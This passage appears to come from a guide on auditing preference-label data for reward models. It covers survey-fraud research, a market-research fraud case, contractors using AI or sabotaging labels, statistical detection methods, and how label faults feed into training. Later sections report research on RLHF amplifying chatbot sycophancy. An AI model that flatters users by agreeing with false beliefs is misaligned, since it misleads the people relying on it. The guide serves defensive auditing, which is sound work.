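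Their most direct prediction is that a contractor's preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing material. Outsiders can't check this because they would need records of who saw what and when. The fictional client could check it without adding any distressing prompts. It would randomly assign half of the contractors to do the distressing comparisons already in their workload first, and the rest to do them last. In between, all 200 would judge the same 20 pairs, each with one answer more validating than the other. If ρ for this choice is about 0.05, the difference between the halves has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The test would probably detect a shift of 6 points or more, but could easily miss the 3-point shift in the example.

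### Unwanted effects and differences in values

A large contractor share suggests mistakes if contractors were supposed to apply a rule, but not if the client asked for their own views. The design effect is the same in both cases, because differences in taste make an average from 200 people as uncertain as equally large differences caused by carelessness.

Clients often hope to explain the differences by age, sex or nationality, but this is easy to get wrong. One analysis of ratings of how offensive 1,500 online comments were found significant effects of race, age, gender and education. It allowed for differences between comments but not between individual raters. When Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed the data in *Who and What?* and added a term for each rater, none of these effects remained significant.

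The estimated differences hardly changed. Black raters gave scores about 0.18 points higher than the comparison group in the first model and 0.19 points higher in the second. But the standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.160, because the first model had treated each person's roughly 50 ratings as if they came from 50 different people. That increase implies a ρ of roughly 0.24. A sample of 262 people was too small to tell whether the groups differ.

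Some group differences appear only on certain items. In the same data, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. An auditor who compared only the groups' overall averages would have missed this. Similarly, an auditor of preference labels can let the weight on a feature such as warmth differ between groups, instead of testing whether one group chooses the warmer answer more often across all pairs.

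The client also has to make sure that groups don't coincide with workplaces. Suppose contractors in one country choose the warmer answer 62% of the time and everyone else chooses it 50% of the time. If the contractors in that country all work for Vendor Y under one supervisor, the cause could be their culture or something the supervisor said. If both vendors employ people from that country and the gap appears at both, a difference in values is much more likely. If the gap appears only at Vendor Y, the client should ask for that team's training material and chat announcements.

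Differences between individuals within a group are harder to interpret, but cognitive interviews and the repeat tests proposed by Ghafouri and colleagues can help rule out misread instructions and unstable choices. In a project that asks for people's own views, the client should keep the unusual labels that remain after these checks. It can also weight the groups to match its users if the vendor hired too many people from one group.

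## Finding fabricated labels

Some contractors deliver labels that don't reflect their own judgment, and a vendor could do the same on a much larger scale. These labels are hard to find because whoever made them has a reason to make them look ordinary. Labels that do look unusual often reflect unusual tastes, and sometimes haste or a misread instruction.

### Who fabricates, and at what stage

Leo Crespi published a paper on the "cheater problem" among survey interviewers in 1945. *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys* (Simmons, Mercer and colleagues, 2016) recounts that Crespi thought the problem had more to do with morale than morality. The few studies it cites on how common the problem is suggest that interviewers rarely falsify more than 5% of a large survey, but those studies could count only the cases that investigators discovered.

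DeMatteis and colleagues, who wrote the AAPOR and ASA task force's report, count only intentional acts as falsification, which makes it hard to prove. If an interviewer leaves an adult off the list of people in a household, the interviewer may have wanted to avoid interviewing that person or may have been poorly trained, or the respondent may have forgotten someone. One omission doesn't show which of these happened, but the same omission in many households would be suspicious. Likewise, a contractor who misreads the guide hasn't fabricated anything, however wrong the labels are.

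The task force sorted falsification by the stage of the survey and by who could commit it, including supervisors, data entry staff and researchers as well as interviewers. Most of the types have a counterpart in preference labels:

| Stage | In a survey | In an order of preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing who answers | An interviewer questions whoever is at home instead of the person selected | Someone other than the verified contractor does the work on a sold or shared account |
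| Collecting answers | An interviewer invents all or part of an interview | A contractor clicks at random, lets an AI model choose, or picks the worse answer on purpose |
| Checking the work | A supervisor invents a back-check | A reviewer logs reviews that never took place |
| Processing the data | Office staff copy a record and change a few answers | The vendor copies labels or generates them with a model |

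The task force left out respondents who cheat, such as someone who takes the same web survey several times to collect the reward. An audit of labels has to include them, because a contractor is both interviewer and respondent.

### Fraud by the firm itself

In April 2025, US prosecutors announced charges against eight people over fabricated survey data sold by two market research companies, Op4G and Slice. According to *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, 2025), three of the defendants were senior leaders at Op4G who decided in 2014 to raise revenue by inventing data.

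One of the eight, Ryan Stoudt, had worked in sales at Op4G and became Slice's chief revenue officer. His *Plea Agreement* (2025), filed in federal court in New Hampshire, describes the scheme. The conspirators recruited employees, relatives and friends to take surveys repeatedly while posing as ordinary participants. They called these people "ants", gave each an ID number, and sent spreadsheets with a separate tab of survey links for each ant.

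Some clients threw out surveys that were finished too quickly or taken repeatedly from the same internet address, and used screening questions to keep out people outside the target group. The conspirators told the ants how to answer the screening questions, how long to spend on each survey, and how to hide their addresses with a virtual private network (VPN). In March 2020, for example, Stoudt emailed several of the others about a survey of adults with psoriasis or psoriatic arthritis who took a particular type of medication. It paid $6 and had no open-ended questions, which he mentioned at the top of the email.

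Sometimes the conspirators mixed false data with real responses, which they called "scrambling the eggs". David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, had used Op4G for a survey on meditation. After the fraud became public, he discarded all his data, although he didn't know whether they were false, according to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers*.

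The two companies billed clients more than $10 million for tainted work, and false data helped generate about 90% of their revenue in the later years. *Third Man Pleads Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, 2026) reports that Frank Hayden and Daniel Harriman pleaded guilty in February 2026 and Stoudt in March, with sentencing scheduled for May and June. Frank Nappo, another executive, pleaded guilty later. Investigators allege that there were at least 64 victims, including Google and Seattle Children's Hospital, according to WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme*. The charges remain allegations against any defendant who has not been convicted.

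The case doesn't involve preference labels, but a dishonest label vendor could cheat even more cheaply. Vendor X charges $60,000 for its 20,000 comparisons, but at Lambert's prices an AI model could label them all for under $200. The model could also write a plausible reason for every choice, so open-ended questions are no longer the obstacle they were for Op4G's ants.

### AI use, sabotage and borrowed accounts

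Contractors can also cheat by using AI, which is how the people on OpenAI's projects lost their jobs. In September 2026, Cox quoted one contractor who said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another, who admitted using it, had felt no joy in the work and "just needed a little boost". Mercor, which had hired two of the people Cox interviewed, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detection, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

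A few interviews can't show what share of labels this affects. But it is a serious problem for an audit because AI-made labels can pass many of the usual checks. A good model will answer most factual gold questions correctly and will often make the same choice when shown the same pair again. The client would then treat the model's choices as evidence of what people prefer.

Cox also spoke to a contractor who had trained models for various AI companies and sometimes chose the worst answer to sabotage the training. At other times the contractor paid no attention and chose at random. Gold questions are quite good at revealing sabotage, because a saboteur does worse than someone who guesses. Someone flipping a coin has less than a 1% chance of getting 4 or fewer of 20 gold questions right. But a contractor with a score that low may have read the scale backwards, or the software may have swapped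 the answers. In Anthropic's 2022 project, someone who confused the "more helpful" task with the "more harmful" one would have looked like a saboteur.

Sold and shared accounts are a different problem because the person doing the work may be careful. AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as the owner of an account on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, and offered 40% of its earnings to anyone who would do the work. Several people in Kenya replied. One said the owner of a Canadian account already gave him 50%, and another said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. They said they got around location checks with residential proxies, which make a connection seem to come from someone's home and are harder to detect than ordinary VPNs.

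Some of this market is a scam. The reporters paid $100 for an account and never received it, so an auditor shouldn't accept sellers' claims about the market's size without checking them. Outlier told the reporters that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting work, and that it monitors behaviour and deactivates fraudulent accounts. But an identity check at sign-up can't show who is using the account a month later.

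Even careful work on borrowed accounts misleads the client about whose judgment it bought and how many people supplied it. Suppose one person makes 200 labels on each of five accounts, and the intraclass correlation is 0.05. For estimating an average, those 1,000 labels are worth about 20 independent ones, compared with about 91 if five people had made them.

### A test on known falsifiers

Statistical detection relies on the idea that people who invent data leave different patterns from people who collect it. Researchers can rarely test this on real fraud because they seldom know which interviewers cheated. Schwanhäuser, Sakshaug and Kosyakova (2022), in *How to Catch a Falsifier*, had that information for a German survey of refugees in which 98 interviewers questioned 4,816 people.

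Three of the interviewers falsified interviews. Routine checks raised suspicion about one, who had invented all 289 of her interviews with individuals, or 6% of the total. Further investigation, which included contacting respondents again and questioning staff, confirmed two more. These two had submitted 62 interviews with individuals between them. They started inventing whole interviews only in the second half of the fieldwork, so nobody knows exactly how many of the 62 were false.

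The researchers calculated 32 indicators for each interviewer, based on how someone might fake an interview while saving time and avoiding attention. Such a person might finish quickly, choose answers that skip follow-up questions, prefer the middle of a scale, and leave out the respondent's phone number. The researchers put all the indicators on a common scale:

z = (interviewer's value − average of all interviewers) / standard deviation

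They set the signs so that a positive z-score was always suspicious, then added up each interviewer's 32 z-scores. They flagged any interviewer whose total was more than 2 standard deviations above the average.

They also tried cluster analysis, in which software measures how far apart two interviewers are on all 32 indicators and groups similar ones together. One version, Ward's linkage, keeps each group as uniform as possible. Another, single linkage, joins groups through their nearest members and tends to leave outliers on their own. All the methods found the three falsifiers, except when the researchers raised the cut-off for the summed score:

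| Method | Falsifiers found, out of 3 | Honest interviewers flagged, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ward's linkage, four groups | 3 | 2 |
| Single linkage | 3 | 3 |
| Summed score, cut-off 1.75 or 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Summed score, cut-off 2.25 | 1 | 2 |

The two honest interviewers that every method flagged had each done fewer than five interviews, so a few unusual respondents could easily have produced their scores. An auditor of labels can avoid most such mistakes by setting a minimum number of labels per labeler or using a multilevel model.

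The results in the last row are a warning against relying on overall accuracy. The higher cut-off missed two of the three falsifiers, including the one who invented 289 interviews, yet it classified 95.9% of interviewers correctly. Flagging nobody at all would have been right for 96.9%. (The published table gives the share of falsifiers missed as 40%, but two out of three is 67%.)

Cluster analysis also required the researchers to judge how many groups to use. One statistical criterion favoured two groups, which would have put 30 interviewers in the suspicious group. Another favoured four, with only five interviewers in the most suspicious group. The researchers chose four partly because they assumed that falsifiers were a small minority. They prefer the simpler summed score, with a lenient cut-off, for a first screening.

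Time-related indicators were among the most useful, along with a preference for middle answers and very positive reports of how the interviews had gone. Of the 32 indicators, 27 pointed in the expected direction. The other five all came from a shorter questionnaire about the household, which contained less information.

The study had only three falsifiers, so it can't show how often these methods would succeed elsewhere. The 289 invented interviews were also fairly easy to detect, because an interviewer who fakes only some answers leaves a weaker pattern. Schwanhäuser and colleagues therefore recommend confirming suspicions by other means before removing data.

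### Indicators for preference labels

Some of the survey indicators have no use here. A contractor who chooses between two answers doesn't record anyone's phone number, and there is no income figure whose digits an auditor could examine. Others need only a little adaptation, and AI use calls for a new one:

| Sign of possible fabrication | Evidence from surveys | A possible honest explanation |
|---|---|---|
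| Time per comparison barely rises with the length of the answers | Strong for short interviews | The contractor reads the answers in another window |
| Almost every choice is "slightly better", with hardly any skips | Fairly strong for middle answers, weak for missing ones | The contractor is cautious |
| Choices nearly always match one AI judge | None | The contractor has similar tastes |
| Written reasons are almost identical | Disputed | The guide suggests stock phrases |

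None of these signs has an established cut-off for preference labels, and the survey results can't supply one. A client could get some evidence by paying 20 people from the pilot to fake 100 labels each, half of them by clicking and half by using AI, and seeing which signs separate the fakes from honest work. People who fake labels on request don't risk losing their jobs, so they may hide it less carefully than real fabricators do.

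The timing check should compare the time each contractor spends on long and short answers. Honest readers take longer over two 300-word answers than over two 50-word ones, whatever their usual speed. Someone who clicks at random, or pastes both answers into a chatbot, may take about as long over either pair. With 200 comparisons per contractor, the correlation between time and length has a standard error of about 0.07, so the client can easily tell a contractor with a correlation of 0.5 from one with no correlation. The check also catches people who leave each comparison open for four minutes to avoid looking too fast.

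Another check counts how often a contractor switches between choosing the left and right answers. If the labelling software places the answers at random, honest choices should switch sides about half the time, even when the contractor always prefers longer answers. Over 200 comparisons, that means about 100 switches, give or take 7. A contractor with 130 switches is more than four standard deviations above this, and may be alternating by hand to seem random. But a script that picks sides at random would pass this check, and so would a contractor who copies an AI model's choices, unless the model favours one side.

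To look for AI use, the client can have several models judge the same pairs and calculate how often each contractor agrees with each model. Everyone should agree on easy pairs, so the client should concentrate on pairs where a model and most people disagree. Suppose an ordinary contractor sides with the model on 12 of 40 such pairs, with a standard deviation of about 3, and someone who copies its choices sides with it on 36. That copier is easy to spot, but a contractor who copies only a fifth of the time will side with the model on about 17, which an honest contractor could do by chance.

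Adding the signs into one total, as in the refugee survey, keeps the client from relying too heavily on any one of them. The client can include gold scores and repeat rates in the total, but should also keep the separate values, because each kind of fabrication leaves a different pattern and needs a different follow-up.

### False alarms from near-duplicates

Someone who copies a real record and changes a few answers can avoid many of these checks, because the copy keeps the natural relationships between answers. In *Don't Get Duped*, Kuriakose and Robbins proposed detecting such copies with a program that finds each respondent's closest match and calculates the share of questions on which the two give the same answer. They treated a survey as likely to contain falsified data if more than 5% of respondents matched someone else on more than 85% of questions. Nearly one in five widely used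 international surveys exceeded that threshold.

Their cut-off came partly from simulations. They created 100,000 artificial surveys, each with 1,000 respondents and 100 yes-or-no questions, and apparently made both answers equally likely. On average, a respondent's closest match gave the same answers to 66% of the questions. No match exceeded 85%, even in a second set of simulations that allowed answers to be related. In two long-running American surveys, fewer than 0.05% of respondents had a match above 85%.

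Simmons and colleagues, who investigated the method for the Pew Research Center, replied that real opinions are rarely split evenly. If two people have a 95% chance of agreeing on each of 100 questions, they have less than a 1% chance of matching on all 100 but more than a 99% chance of matching on at least 85. High match rates also become more likely with fewer questions, fewer possible answers, more respondents, or a population whose members think alike. The cut-off flagged some high-quality American surveys that nobody suspected of containing false data.

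Robbins replied in Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016) that a flag was not proof of fraud and that 85% was not a strict cutoff. He accepted that the flag on a Pew survey of religion in the United States was a false alarm. But he said the program had also led one survey project to discover that it had published the wrong file, and had helped his own project, the Arab Barometer, find a small set of fabricated interviews. In a later post collected by Altmetric, he said that a comparison of 141 tests had ranked near-duplicate checks among the ten most effective.

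Pew had an interest in the outcome because its own surveys were among those in question, but anyone can check its arithmetic. *Can you trust international surveys* (2016), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, also pointed out that the method leaves researchers many choices and compares real data with a simplified baseline. So near-duplicates are worth investigating, but no fixed percentage can separate fraud from ordinary agreement.

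A client could easily make the same mistake with labels by treating two contractors' identical choices as strong evidence of copying. Suppose all 200 contractors in the invented order judge the same 20 pairs of answers, and each independently picks the more popular answer 80% of the time. Two contractors agree on any one judgment with a probability of 0.68, so they agree on all 20 with a probability of 0.68²⁰, or about 0.00045. But 200 contractors form 19,900 pairs, so the client should expect about nine pairs of contractors to make identical choices by chance. If each contractor picks the popular answer 95% of the time, the expected number is about 2,700.

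A better test is to compare the vendors. On these 20 pairs, each vendor's 100 contractors should produce about two identical sets by chance. If Vendor X has 3 and Vendor Y has 40, the client should look at when Vendor Y's contractors worked and whether their written reasons share wording. Shared wording needs a baseline too, because hundreds of honest people will write that an answer is "more accurate and concise". It is much harder to explain why two contractors made the same spelling mistake in the same unusual sentence.

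### What a flag is worth

Even a good test produces many false alarms when fabricators are rare. Suppose 10 of the 200 contractors are fabricators, and the client's test catches 80% of fabricators and wrongly flags 5% of honest contractors. It will flag 8 of the 10 fabricators and 9 or 10 of the 190 honest contractors. A flagged contractor is therefore slightly more likely to be honest than not.

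The same calculation works in odds. Before the test, the odds that a contractor is a fabricator are 10 to 190, or about 0.053. The test is 16 times as likely to flag a fabricator as an honest person (0.80/0.05), so a flag multiplies the odds by 16, to about 0.84. That is a probability of 46%. The result depends heavily on how common fabrication is:

| Fabricators among 200 | Flagged fabricators | Flagged honest contractors | Chance that a flag is right |
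|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 9.9 | 14% |
| 10 | 8 | 9.5 | 46% |
| 40 | 32 | 8 | 80% |

If the client dismissed everyone who was flagged and discarded their labels, it would lose about 1,900 honest labels to get rid of 1,600 fabricated ones, and 400 fabricated labels would remain. Honest people would also lose their income, some flagged only because they read quickly or had unusual tastes.

A second test helps a lot if its mistakes have different causes from the first test's. If such a test had the same error rates as the first and the client applied it only to flagged contractors, about 6 fabricators and 0.5 honest contractors would fail both. But an honest contractor who reads answers in another window will fail every timing test. The client should therefore combine different kinds of evidence, such as timing and gold scores, rather than use several tests of the same kind.

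### Back-checking a contractor

A flag should therefore lead to a back-check rather than the contractor's dismissal. A label has no separate respondent to call, so the client has to check whether the contractor can do the work again.

The client's own team could invite each flagged contractor to a paid video session, confirm their identity, and watch them judge 30 pairs from their earlier work, all with a fairly clear difference between the answers. Suppose honest contractors repeat 85% of such choices, while someone who clicked at random matches the earlier label half the time. If the client requires at least 21 matches, about 1% of honest contractors will fail and about 2% of random clickers will pass. Asking for reasons also helps, although the client shouldn't expect anyone to remember why they chose an answer three weeks ago.

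The session is much worse at detecting AI use. A contractor who copied an AI model's choices might agree with 75% of them when working without the model, because both would often prefer the same answer. That contractor would pass about 80% of the time. The client should therefore compare the contractor's observed work with the rest of the file. The client should seek an explanation if the contractor takes three minutes over long answers in the session but took 40 seconds over equally long ones before, or if their written reasons suddenly become much shorter and plainer.

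An identity check during the session can reveal a borrowed account, but the account's owner could attend the session and leave the ordinary work to someone else. To look for this, the auditor can compare the labeler's preferences and timing in the session with those in the file, and check the file for sudden changes partway through the job.

The client should also back-check some randomly chosen contractors without flags, to get some idea of how ordinary contractors perform in the session. Without that, it can't tell whether a poor result is suspicious or just due to nerves. Random checks are an inefficient way to find the fabricators the test missed. If 2 remain among about 182 unflagged contractors, checking 20 has only a one in five chance of finding either.

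### AI detectors and the contractor's answer

An internal document that Cox obtained forbids reviewers on OpenAI's projects from running written reasons through software that estimates whether AI wrote them. It states that GPTZero and similar tools "are not reliable". These tools also can't help when the contractor only clicks on an answer, because there is no text to examine.

Even a detector with a low error rate will produce false flags over many texts. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of human writing, and a contractor writes 200 short reasons. It will flag about four of them on average, and the chance that it flags at least one is 98%. Looking for contractors with many flags is better than reacting to one, but a person's writing style appears in everything they submit. Someone who writes very formally or uses translation software could trigger the detector repeatedly, even if no AI model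 chose their labels.

People have the same difficulty. The reviewers look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation such as frequent dashes, and suspiciously fast work. Contractors also post examples in Slack and ask each other whether AI wrote them, and one told Cox that "usually the answer is yes". But reviewers can't learn how often they are wrong unless someone checks their judgments against the truth. The client could measure their error rate by giving them a mixture of reasons written by AI and by contractors who were watched as they wrote.

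The internal document also tells reviewers not to explain to contractors why they suspect AI, since this would help them hide it. The concern is reasonable, because Op4G's staff coached the ants to get past clients' checks. But a contractor told only that their work has a problem with "authenticity", the word in one termination letter Cox saw, has no way to answer. DeMatteis and colleagues urge their profession to be careful about accusing people of falsification, and cite proposals for avoiding witch-hunts.

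The client can give a contractor a fair hearing and still protect its methods by showing the labels and times in question without revealing the cut-off or every sign it looked for. The contractor should have several days to reply in their own language, and someone who didn't raise the suspicion should decide. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a screen reader that reads text aloud at high speed, or two relatives who work from the same internet address. If the evidence remains unclear, the client can leave the labels out of training without accusing anyone or withholding pay.

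### When the vendor is the suspect

The vendor normally investigates its own contractors, which makes sense when one person has deceived it but not when supervisors or executives may be involved. At Op4G, the people who answered clients' questions about data quality could have been the ones who organised the fraud. Robbins suspected that most fabrication in international surveys comes from interviewers or the local firms that hire them, and that the organisations coordinating the surveys are victims.

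Comparing contractors with their colleagues also fails if most of them fabricate labels. Suppose 80 of Vendor Y's 100 contractors click at random and have no correlation between time and text length, while the 20 honest ones have a correlation of 0.5. The average correlation is then 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The fabricators are half a standard deviation from the average and the honest contractors are two standard deviations from it, so a search for outliers would flag the honest contractors. The client has to compare Vendor Y with Vendor X, or with a group whose work it has watched.

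An auditor who suspects the vendor should secure the records before raising the matter, because the vendor could alter them afterwards. The auditor can then compare payments with labels. If 100 contractor codes lead to only 15 bank accounts, the client needs to know why. Payments to separate accounts don't prove that the work was honest, since Op4G and Slice paid people for each false survey they completed. Unusually large payments to a few people, or to the vendor's own staff, also deserve attention.

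The auditor should also choose 20 of the vendor's contractors at random and watch each one work, at short notice and without a supervisor present. If 30 of the 100 accounts are false, the chance that a sample of 20 includes none of them is well below one in 1,000. If only 5 are false, the chance is about one in three. A small random check is therefore much better at exposing a dishonest firm than at finding a few dishonest people in an honest one. The vendor could still send stand-ins, so the auditor has to check each person's identity against records the vendor handed over before it knew about the investigation.

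## Tracing label faults into the reward model

Careless contractors who click at random make a reward model underestimate people's preferences. Equally careless contractors who share a habit, such as always choosing the longer answer, can train the model to favor something most people don't prefer. A client with a list of suspect contractors therefore needs to know which kind of fault their labels contain and how much it changed the reward model's scores.

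### Random and systematic faults

Suppose 80% of careful contractors would choose answer A over answer B, and a software error then flips 10% of the labels at random. If p is the true share and η is the share of labels flipped, the recorded share is

p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η

Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowers A's expected share of them from 0.80 to 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74, so its lead in the Bradley-Terry model falls from 1.39 to 1.05. A still wins, as it would at any flip rate below 50%. If 40 of the 200 contractors in the invented order clicked at random, the effect would be the same, because about half their labels would be right by chance.

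More labels can make up for random flips, but the number needed rises steeply with the flip rate. Flipping a fraction η of the labels multiplies each share's distance from 50% by 1 − 2η, so detecting a slight preference takes about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels: 1.6 times with 10% flipped, 6 times with 30%, and 25 times with 40%. Flips also shrink strong preferences the most. If 99% of contractors would reject a dangerous answer, flipping 10% of the labels cuts its reward deficit from 4.6 points to 2.1.

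Now suppose that nobody's labels get flipped, but a fifth of contractors always pick the longer answer. On a pair that careful people split evenly, the longer answer wins 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 60% of the time and gains a lead of 0.41 purely for its length. The table shows the longer answer's lead under each fault:

| Careful contractors who prefer the longer answer | No fault | 10% of labels flipped | A fifth always pick the longer answer |
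|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +1.39 | +1.05 | +1.66 |
| 60% | +0.41 | +0.32 | +0.75 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | +0.41 |
| 40% | −0.41 | −0.32 | +0.08 |
| 20% | −1.39 | −1.05 | −0.58 |

In the fourth row, 60% of careful people prefer the shorter answer and it loses anyway.

Research on noisy labels often combines both kinds of fault in a single number. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), for example, attributes noise to cognitive errors and social biases but describes it with one rate below 50%. It also assumes that, without noise, everyone would choose the same answer, so it counts a sincere minority preference as an error. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) is more realistic in one respect, because it lets the chance of a flip depend on the answers' length and the gap between their scores. If long answers tire contractors, the reward model will be least reliable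 on long answers, even if the mistakes favour neither side.

### How training enlarges a gap

When a developer trains a chatbot to score highly, it usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the new model's probabilities of giving each answer depart from the old ones. Its strength is λ. For an ideal chatbot that strikes the best possible balance between score and penalty,

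new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r/λ)

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use this formula to follow a label fault into the chatbot. If the fault adds Δr to one answer's lead over another, it multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(Δr/λ). Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give either of two equally good answers. The chance of the favoured one then becomes:

| Fault in the labels | Added lead | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
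|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share choosing it rises from 50% to 53% | 0.12 | 53% | 56% | 77% |
| Share choosing it rises from 50% to 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98% |

When the penalty weight λ is 1, the chatbot gives the longer answer exactly as often as contractors chose it. A weaker penalty exaggerates their choices, so even the 3-point shift in the strain hypothesis could become large. Randomly flipped labels matter much less. With λ at 0.1, an answer that 80% of people prefer becomes about a million times as likely as the alternative. Flipping 10% of the labels reduces that to 35,000 times, but the chatbot still almost never gives the worse answer.

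Real training departs from this ideal. A reward model fits thousands of pairs at once and gets many of them slightly wrong. The chatbot has limited capacity and may stop training well before the optimum. It also chooses among countless possible answers, some longer than any the contractors saw. In simulations that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite, the learned reward kept rising after the score from a larger "gold" reward model had begun to fall. The client can therefore use the formula to judge the direction of a fault's effect, but has to measure its size.

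### Experiments with flipped labels

Most experiments on label noise use random faults because they are easy to create. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard method, which is to swap the chosen and rejected answers in a fixed share of pairs picked at random.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran one of the more careful studies, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained a large reward model on human preferences and treated its labels as correct. They then added known amounts of noise to those labels and used them to train a much smaller language model to summarise Reddit posts or hold conversations. They trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model from the labels without a separate reward model. Finally, they used the large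 reward model to measure how often the trained model beat the starting model.

Below 30% noise, each extra 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%. This pattern fits the arithmetic above, in which the number of labels needed rises slowly at first and then very fast.

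Gao and colleagues also tried noise that was more common on close pairs, and concluded that the rate of noise mattered rather than its type. But none of their three types favoured a feature such as length, so the conclusion doesn't extend to systematic faults. Their design would also have hidden some of these faults, because the same reward model supplied the true labels and judged the results. If that model rewarded length, a chatbot that learned to write long answers would have appeared to improve.

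The size of the damage varies a lot between studies. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) reports that flipping 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data, lowered DPO's win rate only from 84.5% to 79.6%, averaged over ten runs. *ROPO* (2024) reports a fall of 14.4% from flipping 20% of the labels in its own setup. Because the results differ so much, a client can't take a safe error rate from either study.

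Studies also differ in how they define noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones instead of flipping them. Its reward models averaged 80.4% accuracy on one benchmark with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7% with half, 72.2% with three quarters and 53.2% with all of them. A random label is right about half the time, so replacing half the labels is roughly like flipping a quarter. In the same experiments, systematic calibration errors did almost no harm. Calibration concerns the strength of a preference rather than its direction, so this result is reassuring about contractors who call every preference strong, but not about contractors who favour long answers.

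### Errors that real contractors make

Estimates of noise in real labels are high, but they mostly measure disagreement. Gao and colleagues collected published rates of 19% to 37% for crowdworkers, counting a label as noisy if it differed from a reference such as an expert's choice. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flagged 39% of the samples in HH-RLHF as noisy. Anthropic's researchers disagreed with their contractors, who were giving their own views, on a similar share of comparisons (37%), so many of the flagged labels may be sincere minority choices.

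*RLTHF* (2025) flipped the human labels that contradicted a reward model's scores, about 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in a set of summaries. One chatbot was then trained on the data with flipped labels and another on the original data. Both beat the starting model, but the one trained with flipped labels improved more. Many of the flips were probably real corrections. However, labels that agree with a reward model are also more consistent and therefore easier to learn from, so the gain doesn't prove that a quarter of the contractors' choices were wrong.

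The same difficulty arises even where answers can be checked. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies random wrong answers, wrong answers from weak models and real annotation mistakes separately, because real noise is often not purely random. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent study for preference labels, in which paid annotators are given a known habit and its effect is traced through to a finished chatbot. The best evidence on systematic faults comes from work on sycophancy, length and style.

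### From agreeable labels to a sycophantic chatbot

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and looked for its source in existing human preference data. People were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views, even after the researchers accounted for truthfulness and other qualities. This linked the labels to the behaviour but didn't show how the labels led to it.

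Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the steps. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and set A to 1 if an answer agrees with it and 0 if it corrects it. At the ideal optimum,

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/λ)) / Z

Here Z is the average of exp(r/λ) over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive if exp(r/λ) is larger on average for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time, agreeing answers score 0.41 points higher, and λ is 0.5. Agreement then rises to 49%. If the starting model agreed only 1% of the time, agreement would rise to about 2%, so the same label fault does far less harm to a model that already corrects people reliably.

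The reward gap comes from mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that contractors choose the agreeing answer in each pair and average them. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the choices, the average reward favours agreement exactly when this average is positive. Counting the pairs in which most contractors prefer agreement can give a different result. Suppose contractors prefer agreement 55% of the time in each of nine pairs, and prefer correction 95% of the time in a tenth. The average log-odds are −0.11, so the average reward favours correction even though agreement wins nine of the ten pairs. Strong optimisation can still push the model towards agreement if a few agreeing answers score extremely high.

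They then tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. They next used best-of-N selection, in which a chatbot writes N answers and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others.

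This is good evidence that a reward gap predicts behaviour, but weaker evidence about contractors, because the experiment started with finished reward models and did not trace their scores back to particular labels. AI labels can produce the same fault. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a reward model built from readable criteria gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the AI labeller was following a constitution that discourages it.

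Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the same person writes a prompt and judges the answers, since that person may believe a mistake the prompt contains. Anthropic's 2022 contractors worked this way. The client in the invented order could test the idea by having contractors write some prompts, then having the writers judge the answers to half of them and other contractors judge the rest.

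### Reading out what a dataset rewards

An auditor who suspects a particular habit can look for it directly. Finding other habits may require searching the whole dataset, and researchers have built several tools for this.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) identify traits from the data instead of choosing them in advance. Their software turns each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes complicated data with a few active features, then finds differences that recur across pairs. They used 32 features per dataset, with about four active in each pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after accounting for length.

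The distinction between measurable and expressed preferences is useful here. A preference is measurable only if the two answers differ in the relevant way. If neither answer in any pair refuses a request, the labels can't show what contractors think of refusals, however good the contractors are. The client can check whether the answers differ in the relevant way before it pays for any labels.

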